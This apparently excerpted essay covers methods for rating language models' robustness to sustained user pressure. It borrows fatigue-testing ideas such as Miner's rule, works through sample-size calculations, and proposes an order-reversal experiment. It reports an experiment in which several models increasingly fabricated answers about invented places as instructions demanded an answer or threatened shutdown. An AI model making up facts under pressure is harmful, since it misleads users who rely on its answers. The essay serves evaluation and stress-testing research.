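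Their results show that a single rating can hide large differences between kinds of pressure. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Against two methods, the extra training increased the computation needed to reach a 50% risk. Against a third, only the safety-trained version reached a 50% risk.

Computation is an awkward unit for rating the model itself, because larger models need more of it to run. With one method, the largest Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% risk as the smallest, but it is also 14 times as large. Counting turns avoids this problem. The attempts Ehghaghi and colleagues counted were also separate prompts rather than turns in one conversation, so their curves show an attacker's effort but not whether a long history weakens the model.

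### Five levels of pressure

An experiment on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, covered part of the first column of such a grid. The models answered questions about places that do not exist, such as the capital of an invented country, under instructions that applied increasing pressure to answer. The score was the share of replies in which the model declined to make something up.

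| Level | Pressure in the instructions | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 87.6% |
| 2 | Encouragement to try even if uncertain | 90.7% |
| 3 | Demand for an answer, with no admission of ignorance allowed | 64.7% |
| 4 | Demand for an answer without exception | 53.7% |
| 5 | Threat of shutdown | 51.5% |

The experimenter set the order of the levels before seeing the results, as a measure of load requires, but the steps between levels turned out to be very uneven. Most of the decline came at level 3, where the instructions first forbade the model to admit ignorance, while the threat of shutdown added little. How forceful an instruction sounds is therefore an unreliable guide to the load it puts on the model.

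The results also show why testing at one pressure level is not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 2.5 72B both had perfect scores at level 1. At level 4, Claude still declined every time, while Qwen declined only 14% of the time, although Qwen's figures come from 70 replies across all conditions.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of conversation length. Three factual questions before the test question left the score at level 4 almost unchanged, at 54.3%. When the three questions were about real places, the score rose to 72.2%. In a smaller test with invented drugs, three questions about real drugs appeared to have the opposite effect, but the two grading methods agreed barely more often than chance. None of these tests repeated the pressure over many turns and recorded when the first failure occurred, so they cannot provide a median.

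### How much testing a low hazard requires

A developer may want to show that a model's hazard is no higher than 1 in 10,000 per turn. At that rate, about 1% of 100-turn conversations would contain a failure.

If the hazard were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent turns would be 0.9999^n. To rule out a higher hazard with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough failure-free turns to bring this chance down to 5%:

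n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The tester therefore needs about 30,000 turns without a failure. If there is one failure, the requirement rises to about 47,000 turns.

The calculation assumes that every turn carries the same independent risk. On that assumption, 30,000 single prompts are as good as 300 conversations of 100 turns. But if the risk changes with length, 30,000 single prompts measure only the risk at turn 1. To rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000 at turn 100, the tester would need about 30,000 conversations that reached turn 100, or three million turns.

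Copying a conversation at turn 99 and sampling thousands of replies would take much less compute than running thousands of long conversations. But the replies would all share one history, so they would give a precise risk for that conversation and little information about others. A realistic rating would probably have to combine many short conversations with fewer long ones, and allow for a higher possible hazard at later turns.

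### A test of Miner's rule

Even a complete grid covers only constant pressure, but a real user may be patient for an hour and then become insistent. If Miner's rule held for models, a tester could predict the effect of such mixtures from the grid. The rule uses only the number of turns a model lasts at each level of pressure, so it can be tested without a unit for measuring pressure.

Suppose that half of all conversations fail by turn 100 under constant mild pressure and by turn 20 under constant strong pressure. Fifty mild turns would then use up half of the model's life (50/100), and ten strong turns would use up the other half (10/20). A researcher would run many conversations with 50 mild turns followed by ten strong ones, and many others with the ten strong turns first. Miner's rule predicts that half of the conversations in each group will have failed by turn 60.

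Agreement would not be enough to show that the model wears down, because a fixed, independent risk of failure on each turn would produce the same result. If the risk per mild turn leaves half of the conversations intact after 100 turns, about 71% will survive 50 mild turns. About 71% will also survive ten strong turns, so about 50% (0.71 × 0.71) will survive both sets, in either order.

The timing of the failures can distinguish the two explanations. If each turn had an independent chance of failure, 29% of the conversations would fail during the 50 mild turns. If damage accumulated and all conversations started out about equally strong, few would fail that early, and most failures would occur near turn 60.

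The reversed order is the more informative part of the test. If the risk on each turn depends only on that turn's pressure, the order cannot affect how many conversations survive all 60 turns, so a difference between the orders would mean that earlier turns had changed the effect of later ones.

| Result at turn 60 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Half fail in both orders, with many early failures | Independent chance is enough |
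| Half fail in both orders, mostly near turn 60 | Damage accumulates roughly as Miner's rule predicts |
| More fail when strong pressure comes first | Strong pressure leaves the model more vulnerable to mild pressure |
| Fewer fail when strong pressure comes first | Early strong pressure makes the model more cautious |
| The same share fails in both orders, but not half | The rule's sum is wrong, although order has no visible effect |

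If a model failed less often when strong pressure came first, the result would resemble the effect of the early overloads on the Comet's test section. The likely cause would be that a series of firm refusals encouraged the model to keep refusing.

The messages would have to make sense in both orders, because a user who starts angry and calms down is having a different conversation from one who gradually loses patience. With about 390 conversations in each order, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 50% and 60%.

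If the rule holds, even for reasons unrelated to wear, a few tests at constant pressure could predict how well a model withstands pressure from many kinds of user. If order matters, the grid would also have to include typical sequences of pressure, which testers would need to identify from records of real conversations.
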